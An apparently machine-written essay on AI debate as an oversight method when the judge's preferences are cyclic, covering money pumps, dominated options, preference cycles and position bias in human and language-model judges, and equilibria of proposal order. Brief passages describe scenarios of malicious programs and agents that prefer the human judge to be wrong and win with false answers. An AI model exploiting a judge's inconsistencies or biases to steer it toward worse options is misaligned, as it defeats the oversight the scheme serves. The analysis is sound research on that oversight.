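# Debate between opposed proposers when the judge's preferences are inconsistent

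## The debate game, inconsistent preferences and dominated options

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems put forward competing answers or plans, each argues for its own and against the other's, and a judge, normally a person, decides which did better. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find a good plan or spot the flaw in a bad one alone can still tell which of two opposed experts has the better case.

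Much of the work on debate concerns questions that have a right answer, but its designers also intend it for choices, such as which action to take or which plan to adopt. Choices have to be judged by the judge's preferences instead of a right answer, and those preferences can be inconsistent. A judge may prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. No plan is then the judge's favourite, and it is unclear what two systems competing for the judge's approval will propose. The most important outcome to rule out is that they propose a plan that is worse in every respect than another available plan.

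### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five steps.

1. Both agents see a question. It may come with material attached: "Should we interview Eve?", for instance, with a résumé and links to past work.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
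4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The system's final output is the opening answer. After training, the agents can stop at step 2, because the arguments were needed only during training, when an agent that opened with a bad answer lost the game. A single network can play both sides. Human time is expensive, so a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates.

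When the answers are options to choose between, "proposer" describes each of the two opposed systems better than "debater". The judge is the person or model that compares the proposers' options.

The case for the game rests on the claim, which Irving and colleagues regard as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one true and one false, by taking turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels that the programs had chosen against each other, it picked the true digit over the false one 88.9% of the time, though this task was also easier because it had to choose between only two digits. A digit has a correct label whoever judges it, but a choice between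 two plans for a city's transport may have no such correct answer. Even if both proposers told the whole truth about both plans, the judge would still have to weigh one against the other. Irving and colleagues illustrate this kind of choice with a holiday example, but even that assumes a judge who can rank the destinations.

### Verdicts as numbers

The judge's verdicts can be written as a comparison function C, where C(x, y) is the verdict on option x against option y, a number from −1 to 1. It is positive when the judge prefers x and negative when the judge prefers y, and C(x, y) = −C(y, x). Binary verdicts give only the winner, so C is always 1 or −1. Graded verdicts also show how much better the winner was, or how often it would win if the judge decided many times.

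Whether the judge picks a winner or gives a score affects how the proposers behave. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is behind in a win-or-lose game has a reason to gamble, as Go players do when they start a large fight late in a losing position. In a debate, the gamble can be a misleading statement. If the judge instead gives one side a score between −1 and 1 and the other side its negative, a proposer has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score. However, the judge then has to produce a meaningful score.

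If one proposer proposes x and the other proposes y, the first receives C(x, y) and the second receives C(y, x). These payoffs sum to zero, so the contest is a zero-sum game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed move loses to another move, and the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with probability one third.

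If the judge can rank the options, both proposers offer the top-ranked one in equilibrium. In voting theory, an option that the judge prefers to every other in direct comparison is a Condorcet winner. A judge can have a Condorcet winner without having a complete ranking, but some judges have neither.

### Cycles, incomparable options and effects of presentation

"Inconsistent" covers several different conditions, and they do different things to C.

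A cycle is a set of preferences that run in a circle. It need not involve any confusion, as Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an example about cups of coffee. Suppose you cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When you taste no difference, you prefer less sugar for the sake of your health. You can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three because you have a sweet tooth. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference is firm and has a sensible reason. C is well defined here, but it has no top option because each option loses to another.

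Options can also be incomparable. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, which philosophers call a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. You are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars, so adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it, but adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you with no preference between it and the album.

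The debate game allows for some gaps in the judge's preferences. Irving and colleagues would let a proposer argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and would have the judge reward that answer if the argument for it holds up. They also see a danger in rewarding it too readily, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say you don't know.

In the comparison function, a verdict of 0 can mean either indifference or a gap. Binary verdicts are worse because they force the judge to pick, so a judge without cyclic preferences can still give cyclic verdicts. Suppose the judge tosses a coin whenever there is a gap, and compares an egg, the egg with a dollar, and an album. The judge always prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If the coin then favours the egg over the album, and the album over the egg with a dollar, the verdicts form a cycle. With two independent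 tosses, this happens one time in four (a simple calculation, not a published result).

A verdict may also depend on presentation, such as who spoke first, who spoke last, or how long the answers were. Irving and colleagues treat one form of this as a sign of failure, where the judge still changes sides with every new statement when the debate is nearly over. They note that asking for the judge's opinion after different statements can measure this. To address an advantage to the first or second speaker, they suggest simultaneous statements, two debates with the roles reversed, or a points handicap like the one in Go.

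Reversing the roles corresponds to averaging over both speaking orders when computing C. Suppose the judge picks x nine times in ten when x comes first, but only three times in ten when y comes first. A single verdict on x against y depends on how these two rates are combined. Averaging them gives x a win rate of 0.6, so C(x, y) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The requirement that C(x, y) = −C(y, x) now holds because the averaging imposes it. Averaging also removes a bias towards the first speaker, but not a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length is the same in both orders.

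### Dominated options and money pumps

An option is dominated if another available option is better on every criterion the judge cares about. The better option must actually be available, so a mediocre plan is not dominated merely because one can imagine a better one. Thornley uses a slightly wider definition, in which the other option only has to be better in some respect and worse in none. Under that definition, an option that ties with another on one criterion and loses on the rest is also dominated.

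Choosing a dominated option looks like a mistake whatever the judge wants. Someone unsure how to trade cost against quality can still be sure that a plan that costs more and has lower quality than another is the wrong choice. Why would a judge who rejects such a plan in a direct comparison end up with it?

The classic answer is the money pump, a series of trades that ends in a loss even though you welcome each one. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank means only slightly less salary. But you prefer assistant to full, because the gap in pay is large. You start with the full professorship. The dean lets you switch to the assistant post for a $20 bribe, then to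 the associate post for another $20, then back to the full professorship for another $20. You agreed to every trade, and you now have your original contract minus $60.

Gustafsson takes such cases to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. For debate, the useful lesson is the narrower one that a judge who answers each comparison sincerely can still be led from an option to a dominated version of it, even without a corrupt dean. Any process that keeps replacing the current option with whatever beats it runs the same risk.

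Gaps can also lead an agent to a dominated option. If you start with the egg and a dollar, swapping them for the album does not go against your preferences, and neither does swapping the album for the egg alone, but after both swaps you have lost a dollar. Thornley replies that nothing compels you to make both. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. Someone who gave up the egg and a dollar would then refuse the egg alone. The policy never requires acting against a preference if strict preferences are transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z) and the agent knows which offers are coming and reasons back from the last of them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this with a formal choice rule for agents with gaps and proves that the rule protects them from sure losses, even under uncertainty.

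So incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices. But this result helps a debate protocol only within two limits. The policy requires a memory of what the judge has already turned down, and a judge who sees one pair of options per debate has no such memory unless the protocol supplies it. Thornley's guarantee also depends on transitive preferences, which a cycle violates. Suppose someone has given up the full professorship for the assistant post and is then offered the associate post. Under the policy they must refuse it, because they like it less than the full professorship, even though they prefer it to the post they hold. Following the policy stops the money pump, but requires them to act against one of their own preferences.

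### The four-option example

A small example makes it possible to check these claims by hand. There are four options, A, B, C and D, and three criteria, which could be cost, speed and reliability. From best to worst, the orders are:

- criterion 1: A, D, B, C
- criterion 2: B, C, A, D
- criterion 3: C, A, D, B

The judge prefers whichever of two options wins on more criteria. In the table, the graded verdict is the number of criteria favoring the winner minus the number against it, divided by three.

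| Pair | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Winner | Binary verdict | Graded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C and A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D and B | D | B | D | D, 2 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C and D | D | C | C | C, 2 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A and D | A | A | A | A, 3 to 0 | 1 | 1 |

A, B and C form a cycle, although each criterion alone ranks the options consistently. Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. A dominates D because it ranks higher on all three criteria, and no other option dominates anything.

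D still isn't an obvious loser. It beats B, and each has one win. Only the graded verdicts show that A beat D completely.

The dean's trick works here without money. If the judge starts with A and compares it with C, C wins. B then beats C, and D beats B. These three comparisons, each decided 2 to 1, lead the judge from A to D, the only option that A beats on everything.

A judge who foresaw this whole series would stop earlier. They would accept C but decline B, because B leads to D and they prefer C to D. Gustafsson answers this objection by changing the order of the offers, and his construction carries over to the four options. The judge holds A and is first offered D in exchange. If the judge declines, the next offer is B for A, and if the judge declines again, the last is C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. A judge who reasons backward from the last offer knows they would take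 C over A there. The middle offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then effectively a choice between D and B, so the judge's foresight leads them to take D, the dominated option.

Gustafsson discusses a rule for a judge who can look at all four options at once. The rule discards an option if some available rival beats both it and everything it beats. Here it discards only D, because A beats D and also beats B, the only option that D beats. If only B and D are available, however, the rule permits D. Whether A is still available when D comes up depends on the debate protocol, especially on whether the proposers move in turn or at the same time.

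### Where the question arose

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, had worked on related schemes in a series of blog posts about controlling AI, which are copied on the website Arbital. One of them, *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, starts with ten programs of human-level ability, of which perhaps one or two are helpful and the others may be malicious. Any program can propose an action, any other can challenge it, and the user arbitrates the argument. If the challenge succeeds, the action is blocked, the challenger gains points and the proposer loses them. Christiano offered this as a very rough proposal and guessed that it would work if and only if the arguments worked.

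Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* replaces the crowd with two teams. An employer has hired people much smarter than himself and cannot judge their work, even afterwards. Team A tries to produce a plan that the employer thinks is good, and team B tries to convince him that it is not. Ideally team B knows everything team A knows and can listen in on its thinking, which would make it hard for team A to mislead deliberately. Both teams must care far more about winning than about which plan the employer adopts; otherwise team B might go easy on a bad plan it likes. For the same reason, if a team's plan fails, a fresh team should submit the next one.

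A clever team B may always be able to find some fault, but Christiano did not think this was a big problem. He wrote that if team B can improve on the plan at all, the plan is probably not the best, but that at some point the employer should accept it anyway if team B has found nothing serious. He suggested holding several rounds of rebuttal, requiring team B to find significant flaws, and allowing a tie, in which the employer drops the plan but team B still earns nothing.

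Cyclic preferences make the problem harder to ignore. In the four-option example, every option loses to another, so team B could defeat any plan if it only had to name something the employer prefers. If it had to name something better on every criterion, it could defeat option D but not A, B or C.

Team B in that scheme is a critic and need not offer a plan. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital, Christiano compares two proposals instead. He found it hard to imagine scoring an action in isolation, because the right score depends on what else the system could have done, but much easier to say which of two actions is better. One learning system could supply both proposals, and neither side would have to move second. Christiano argued that when the comparisons are not transitive, such a system is optimising for the equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which C is the payoff.

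## How consistent human and AI judges are

Christiano's point about intransitive comparisons would matter little if judges almost never made them. Psychologists have looked for cycles in people's choices since at least the 1960s, and computer scientists now count them in the judgments of language models. Both have found cycles, but in either case a judge who wavers or makes mistakes can give the same answers as one whose preferences really are cyclic.

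### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment that much of the later work builds on. He asked people to choose between two gambles at a time from a set of five. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave the same gambles to language models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. The last column below is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize.

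| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone choosing between two gambles takes the larger prize if the chances of winning are nearly the same, and the better chance otherwise. The chances in neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24, about four percentage points. A person who ignores a gap that small chooses gamble 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 4 over 5. But the chances in gambles 1 and 5 differ by about 17 points, which is too much to ignore, so the person chooses 5 over 1.

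Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes, has preferences of the same kind. Each use of the rule lowers the average payoff only slightly, but the losses add up. Going from gamble 5 to gamble 1 adds 25 cents to the prize at each step and lowers the average payoff from $1.83 to $1.46 overall. A judge who compares plans by price and reliability could end up with a worse plan in the same way if they miss small differences in reliability.

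Tversky made the small differences easy to overlook by showing the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, without numbers. He picked eight students whose answers in a preliminary session leaned towards the cycle, and had them compare each pair 20 times. Most of them then showed the cycle. The experiment is evidence that some people's choices can run in a circle, but it reveals little about how common such people are, because he selected students who already leaned that way.

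### Cyclic preferences or changing ones

Suppose a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60% of the time. Tversky's test used the majority choice for each pair, so it would count this as a cycle. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that such choices are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because the person's ranking may be consistent at every moment but change over time.

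An experiment can test this explanation. A ranking of x, y and z can agree with at most two of "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". If every answer comes from some ranking, the frequencies of these three choices therefore add up to no more than 200%. Changing rankings can explain the 60% choices, which add up to 180%, but could not explain 70% at each step, which would add up to 210%.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, pair the 60% example with an opposite one. A judge always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. The majority choices contain no cycle, yet no mixture of rankings produces these frequencies, because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z.

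Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of the results fit preferences that vary but are always transitive. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that their test assumes a person's answers are independent of one another, and that looking only at frequencies discards evidence. In an invented example, two people each choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time. One picks a ranking at the start of each session and keeps to it, so no session contains a cycle. The other answers each question independently, so a third of the sessions contain a cycle (8/27 in one direction plus 1/27 in the other). Their frequencies are identical, so only the pattern of answers within a session distinguishes them.

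Later tests have not settled the dispute. Wasson, Davis-Stober and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's choices were transitive once the analysis allowed for variation, including a 2025 study of moral judgments. But David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported in 2018 that cycles were the most common pattern for some lotteries they had designed to produce them, even after they allowed for noisy transitive preferences.

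Two proposers face much the same situation whichever side is right. Suppose C is the judge's average verdict, and the judge picks x over y, y over z, and z over x 60% of the time each. Then C = 0.2 for each of these comparisons, so the comparison function contains a cycle even if the judge never held a cyclic preference.

### Panels of consistent judges

A group can produce a cycle in the same way. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in the eighteenth century with voters whose rankings, from best to worst, are:

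- voter 1: A, B, C
- voter 2: B, C, A
- voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three criteria in the four-option example give the same rankings when D is left out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation that majority preferences can be cyclic to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

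A larger panel does not prevent a cycle if its members split evenly among the three rankings, since every majority is still two to one. If verdicts are graded, two judges are enough to produce a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one judge picks x over y with probability 0.9, y over z with 0.6 and x over z with 0.9, which fits the ranking x, y, z. The other judge's probabilities for the same comparisons are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so on average x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

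A model trained to stand in for human judges may therefore learn cyclic preferences that no individual judge has. Collecting more verdicts would only make it learn the cycle more accurately.

### Cycles in AI judges

Language models already judge other models' work on a large scale, often by comparing two answers to the same instruction. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that includes coding problems and requests for information. For each instruction, they took answers from three models and had the judge compare every pair in both orders, twice per order. They then averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. An instruction counted as non-transitive if the three averaged preferences contradicted one another.

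The study used trios of models with large or small gaps in quality, as measured by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The percentages are the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three models were non-transitive.

| Models that wrote the answers | Gap, first to second | Gap, second to third | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
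| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | large | large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | large | small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | small | large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | small | small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when all three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. The higher rate is more relevant to debate, because two well-trained proposers will probably offer options of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed near 25%, which is what coin tosses would give, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three verdicts are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart.

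A count of cycles ignores how strong the preferences are. If the judge always prefers A to B and B to C, choosing A over C 49% of the time counts the same as never choosing it. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each win rate was from the rate implied by the other two. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and derives the odds of winning from the difference between scores. If x beats z at odds of four to one and y beats z at two to one, x should beat y at two to one. GPT-4-Turbo was again least consistent on the closely matched trio.

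Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 served as the baseline in turn. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores brought the ranking slightly closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

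Changing the prompt did little to remove cycles. A checklist reduced them slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more cycles. Allowing ties increased both order sensitivity and cycles.

Newer AI judges also have cyclic preferences. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a low rate per triple can still produce cycles in many documents. Twenty options form 1,140 triples, and proposers who can search a large space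 of plans have far more than twenty options.

More capable models may be more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that cycles become rarer as capability rises, although it measured models' own preferences over outcomes, not their verdicts as judges. Song and colleagues had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 make a total of 60,000 choices between gambles, using Tversky's and others like them. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 instances, all in versions tuned for conversation or instructions. But their tests would not catch a model that guesses, because choosing each option half the time satisfies both definitions of transitivity they used.

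*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking about each criterion separately also reduces cycles in AI judges' preferences but does not eliminate them. In the four-option example, it would eliminate them.

### Position bias

Much of the inconsistency that Xu and colleagues found comes from position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer is in a particular place. Their counts for GPT-4-Turbo add up to 180 cyclic cases across the four trios, and 178 of these included at least one comparison whose winner depended on the order of the answers. They conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some cycles remain when the order is swapped, but two cases are weak evidence for that. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random.

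Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It follows that, if a judge always names a winner, swapping the order must change its verdict on a share of pairs at least twice as large as the gap, which is about 17% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Qwen 3 8B. The true share can be much higher, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can have a gap of zero.

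Position bias also depends on the task. The small model GPT-4o-mini had a gap of only 0.047 in Norman and colleagues' test, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, gives sensitivity to order as one reason for caution about asking models to rank many cases at once.

*BayesJudge* (2026), by contrast, found that GPT-4o-mini favored the second option when comparing summaries. Order affected 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them the model picked whichever summary came second both times. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark of long texts, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs when their order was swapped.

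Claude Haiku 4.5 varies in a similar way. Its gap was only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* counts 908 affected comparisons, and in 794 of them Haiku picked the second summary both times. On the same summaries, DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 affected comparisons and leaned only mildly towards the second. A designer would therefore have to measure position bias on the kind of options being debated.

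Averaging over both orders keeps a strong position bias from deciding who wins, but it makes graded verdicts understate how much better the winner is. Suppose, using the Bradley–Terry formula, that a judge with no position bias would pick the better option 73% of the time (C = 0.46). With a strong bias towards the first position, the same judge might pick the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, and C falls to 0.10. *OSCAR* (2026) reports this effect in real judges. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to quality was 54% of the value obtained by modelling position bias directly.

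### Telling noise from a stable cycle

A judge with one firm ranking will still produce some cycles by mistake. If it gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e, a short calculation shows that three options form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% therefore gives cycles 9% of the time. Such a judge would match GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rates of 4% to 8% if it erred on roughly 4% to 9% of comparisons.

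Repeating the comparisons can distinguish between the two explanations. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 20 answers will almost never be wrong, so accidental cycles disappear and stable ones remain. The table also includes the kind of judge that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober described, whose ranking changes between rounds.

| Judge | One round of comparisons | Majority over many rounds |
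|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with random errors | Occasional cycles | No cycle |
| A consistent ranking that changes between rounds | No cycle | Possibly a cycle |
| A stable cycle | The same cycle | The same cycle |

Repeating a question only helps if the judge's errors vary. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again, yet both had strong position bias. Tests therefore also need to vary the order and wording, and check whether a preference cycle persists within each version.

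Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring consistency within a round separately from agreement between rounds. For consistency within a round, they use a coefficient that Kendall and Smith introduced for human judges. It equals 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so the number of cyclic triples is the total number of triples minus the sum of these counts over all options.

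In the four-option example, A and C have two wins each, and B and D have one. Of the four triples, 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 are cyclic, which is the maximum for four options, so the coefficient is 0, the lowest possible. The judge still prefers A to D on every criterion, so even a maximally cyclic judge can recognise a dominated option when comparing it directly with the better one.

When Pokharel and colleagues had models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a round, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one round to the next, so neither measure could have replaced the other.

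Chawla and colleagues used repeated comparisons to test whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' choices. They gave seven open models 50 items in each of four tasks, and asked about every pair in both orders and four wordings. If there is one ranking and the noise is independent, then whenever x usually beats y and y usually beats z, the rate at which x beats z must be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The models broke this condition more than noise alone would explain, even within a single order and wording. However, the condition is stricter than requiring that there be no cycles. If x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 60% of the time and x beats z 80% of the time, the condition fails but there is no cycle.

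Chawla and colleagues explain the results as a mixture of several rankings, each with its own noise, and suggest that models have learned the conflicting values of many writers. But that suggestion doesn't easily explain why, in their own results, nearly five rankings were needed to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, since the answer doesn't depend on values.

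Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each of 60 sets contained every pairing of seven violations. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets and contained a cycle in the other 24. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking with at least 90% certainty on every pair, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Unlike Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, theirs don't allow for errors within a ranking, which may explain part of the disagreement.

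Swapping the order of the violations changed either the ranking or which triples were cyclic in 26 of 30 cases. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have clear, similar rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Pooling verdicts can hide inconsistency as well as create it, so anyone testing for cycles has to check the verdicts on each set of options before combining them.

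## Proposals made in turn

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One proposer, Alice, first names Alaska. The other, Bob, hears her answer and names Bali. Irving and colleagues claim that if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, these two moves are enough to find the best one, as long as both sides play perfectly. Alice can win only by naming the best destination, because Bob can beat any other answer by naming a better one.

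Alice and Bob may still argue about facts, such as whether your passport will arrive in time for Bali, but they cannot change their proposals. If Alice switched to Hawaii after hearing "Bali", she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. So each makes one proposal, and Bob knows Alice's when he makes his. To isolate the effect of this order, assume that the judge already knows the relevant facts, so that arguments do not change C.

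The system could output either the first answer, which needs no reply or judge after training, or the winning answer, which needs a reply and a verdict on every question.

### A judge with a favourite

The holiday claim requires only that the judge have a Condorcet winner, w, not a full ranking. If the first proposer names anything else, the second replies with w and wins. If the first proposer names w, any other reply loses, so the second's best reply is to repeat w, which the rules allow, and draw. The first proposer can avoid losing only by naming w, so w is both the first answer and the winning answer, even if the judge's preferences among the other options form a cycle.

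Irving and colleagues also write the two-move debate as a logical formula: there is an x such that, for every y, the judge sides with x. The formula is true if there is a Condorcet winner and false if every option loses to some other option.

The winning answer is reliable only if the first proposer plays well. Suppose the judge ranks Alaska first, then Bali, then Hawaii, then a week at home. If Alice proposes the week at home, Bob gets the same reward for proposing Hawaii as for proposing Alaska, because the verdict is binary.

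The proof also depends on there being exactly two proposers. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models AI agents that know the truth and choose in turn between two possible answers, each having seen the earlier choices. Each agent mainly wants the human to pick its answer, slightly prefers the human to be wrong, and finds the truth slightly easier to argue for. With two agents, both answer correctly because a false first answer would lose to a true second one, as in the holiday example. With three agents, all answer wrongly. Every agent adds evidence for its own answer, so two agents who give the false answer outweigh a third who gives the true one. More generally, the agents answer correctly if their number is even and wrongly if it is odd. The pattern reverses if the false answer is easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the human to be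 right.

### Binary verdicts in a cycle

Suppose that the judge's preferences have no Condorcet winner and that the judge never declares a tie between two different options. Every option then loses to at least one other. The second proposer can beat whatever the first proposer names, so the first proposer always receives −1 and has no reason to name one option rather than another.

The table shows what this means in the four-option example, where A dominates D. The last two columns are for graded verdicts.

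| First answer | Winning replies, binary verdicts | Worst defeat, graded verdicts | Best replies, graded verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1/3 | C |
| B | A or D | 1/3 | A or D |
| C | B | 1/3 | B |
| D | A or C | 1 | A |

With binary verdicts, D is as good a first answer as any other. D can win only if the first proposer names B, the only option that D beats. The second proposer can then win with either A or D. If the first proposer picks at random and the second breaks ties by tossing a coin, D is the first answer one time in four and the winning answer one time in eight.

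Bob, the second proposer, has an advantage because he chooses his option after seeing Alice's, like a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the other's hand first. This advantage is not position bias, since Bob wins even if the judge ignores the order of the answers. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both speaking orders therefore does not remove the advantage.

The first proposer can never do better than a draw against a perfect opponent, whatever the judge's preferences, because the second proposer can always give the same answer. The first proposer can force a draw only by naming an option that no other option beats.

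When the second proposer is weak, the first proposer's chance of winning depends on its answer. If the second proposer picks at random from the other three options, A and C each win two times in three as first answers, while B and D each win one time in three, so early training would favour A and C. As the second proposer gets better at finding winning replies, these differences gradually disappear, along with the first proposer's reason to avoid D.

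### Graded verdicts and the smallest worst defeat

Graded verdicts give the first proposer a reason to choose carefully even when it is bound to lose. The second proposer picks the reply that beats the first answer by the most. Knowing this, the first proposer names the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

Voting theorists call this the Simpson–Kramer or minimax rule. *Split Cycle* (2020) credits it to Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977, and defines the winners as the candidates whose largest majority loss is smallest. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) calls it maximin, because the winners are also the candidates whose worst margin is highest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so the rule selects one whenever it exists.

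In the four-option example, D's worst defeat is to A, by 1, while the other three options lose by at most 1/3. The rule excludes D as a first answer but leaves A, B and C tied. If the first proposer names B, A and D each beat it by 1/3 as replies, so D can still win.

If the second proposer usually finds the best reply but sometimes picks at random, the first answers are no longer tied, and the first proposer does best by naming A. Against a random reply, A scores 1/3 on average, C scores 1/9 and B scores −1/9. Ranking the options by these averages gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score, which counts the points an option earns from its place in each ranking. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* discusses a refinement called leximin that, with three candidates, also breaks maximin ties by Borda score.

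The option with the smallest worst defeat is not necessarily a good one. Suppose the judge is choosing among a trip to Bali and three itineraries for Alaska. The judge prefers each Alaska itinerary to Bali by 0.2, but also prefers the first itinerary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by 0.4. The worst defeat is 0.4 for each Alaska itinerary and 0.2 for Bali, so the first proposer names Bali, even though the judge prefers every other option to it.

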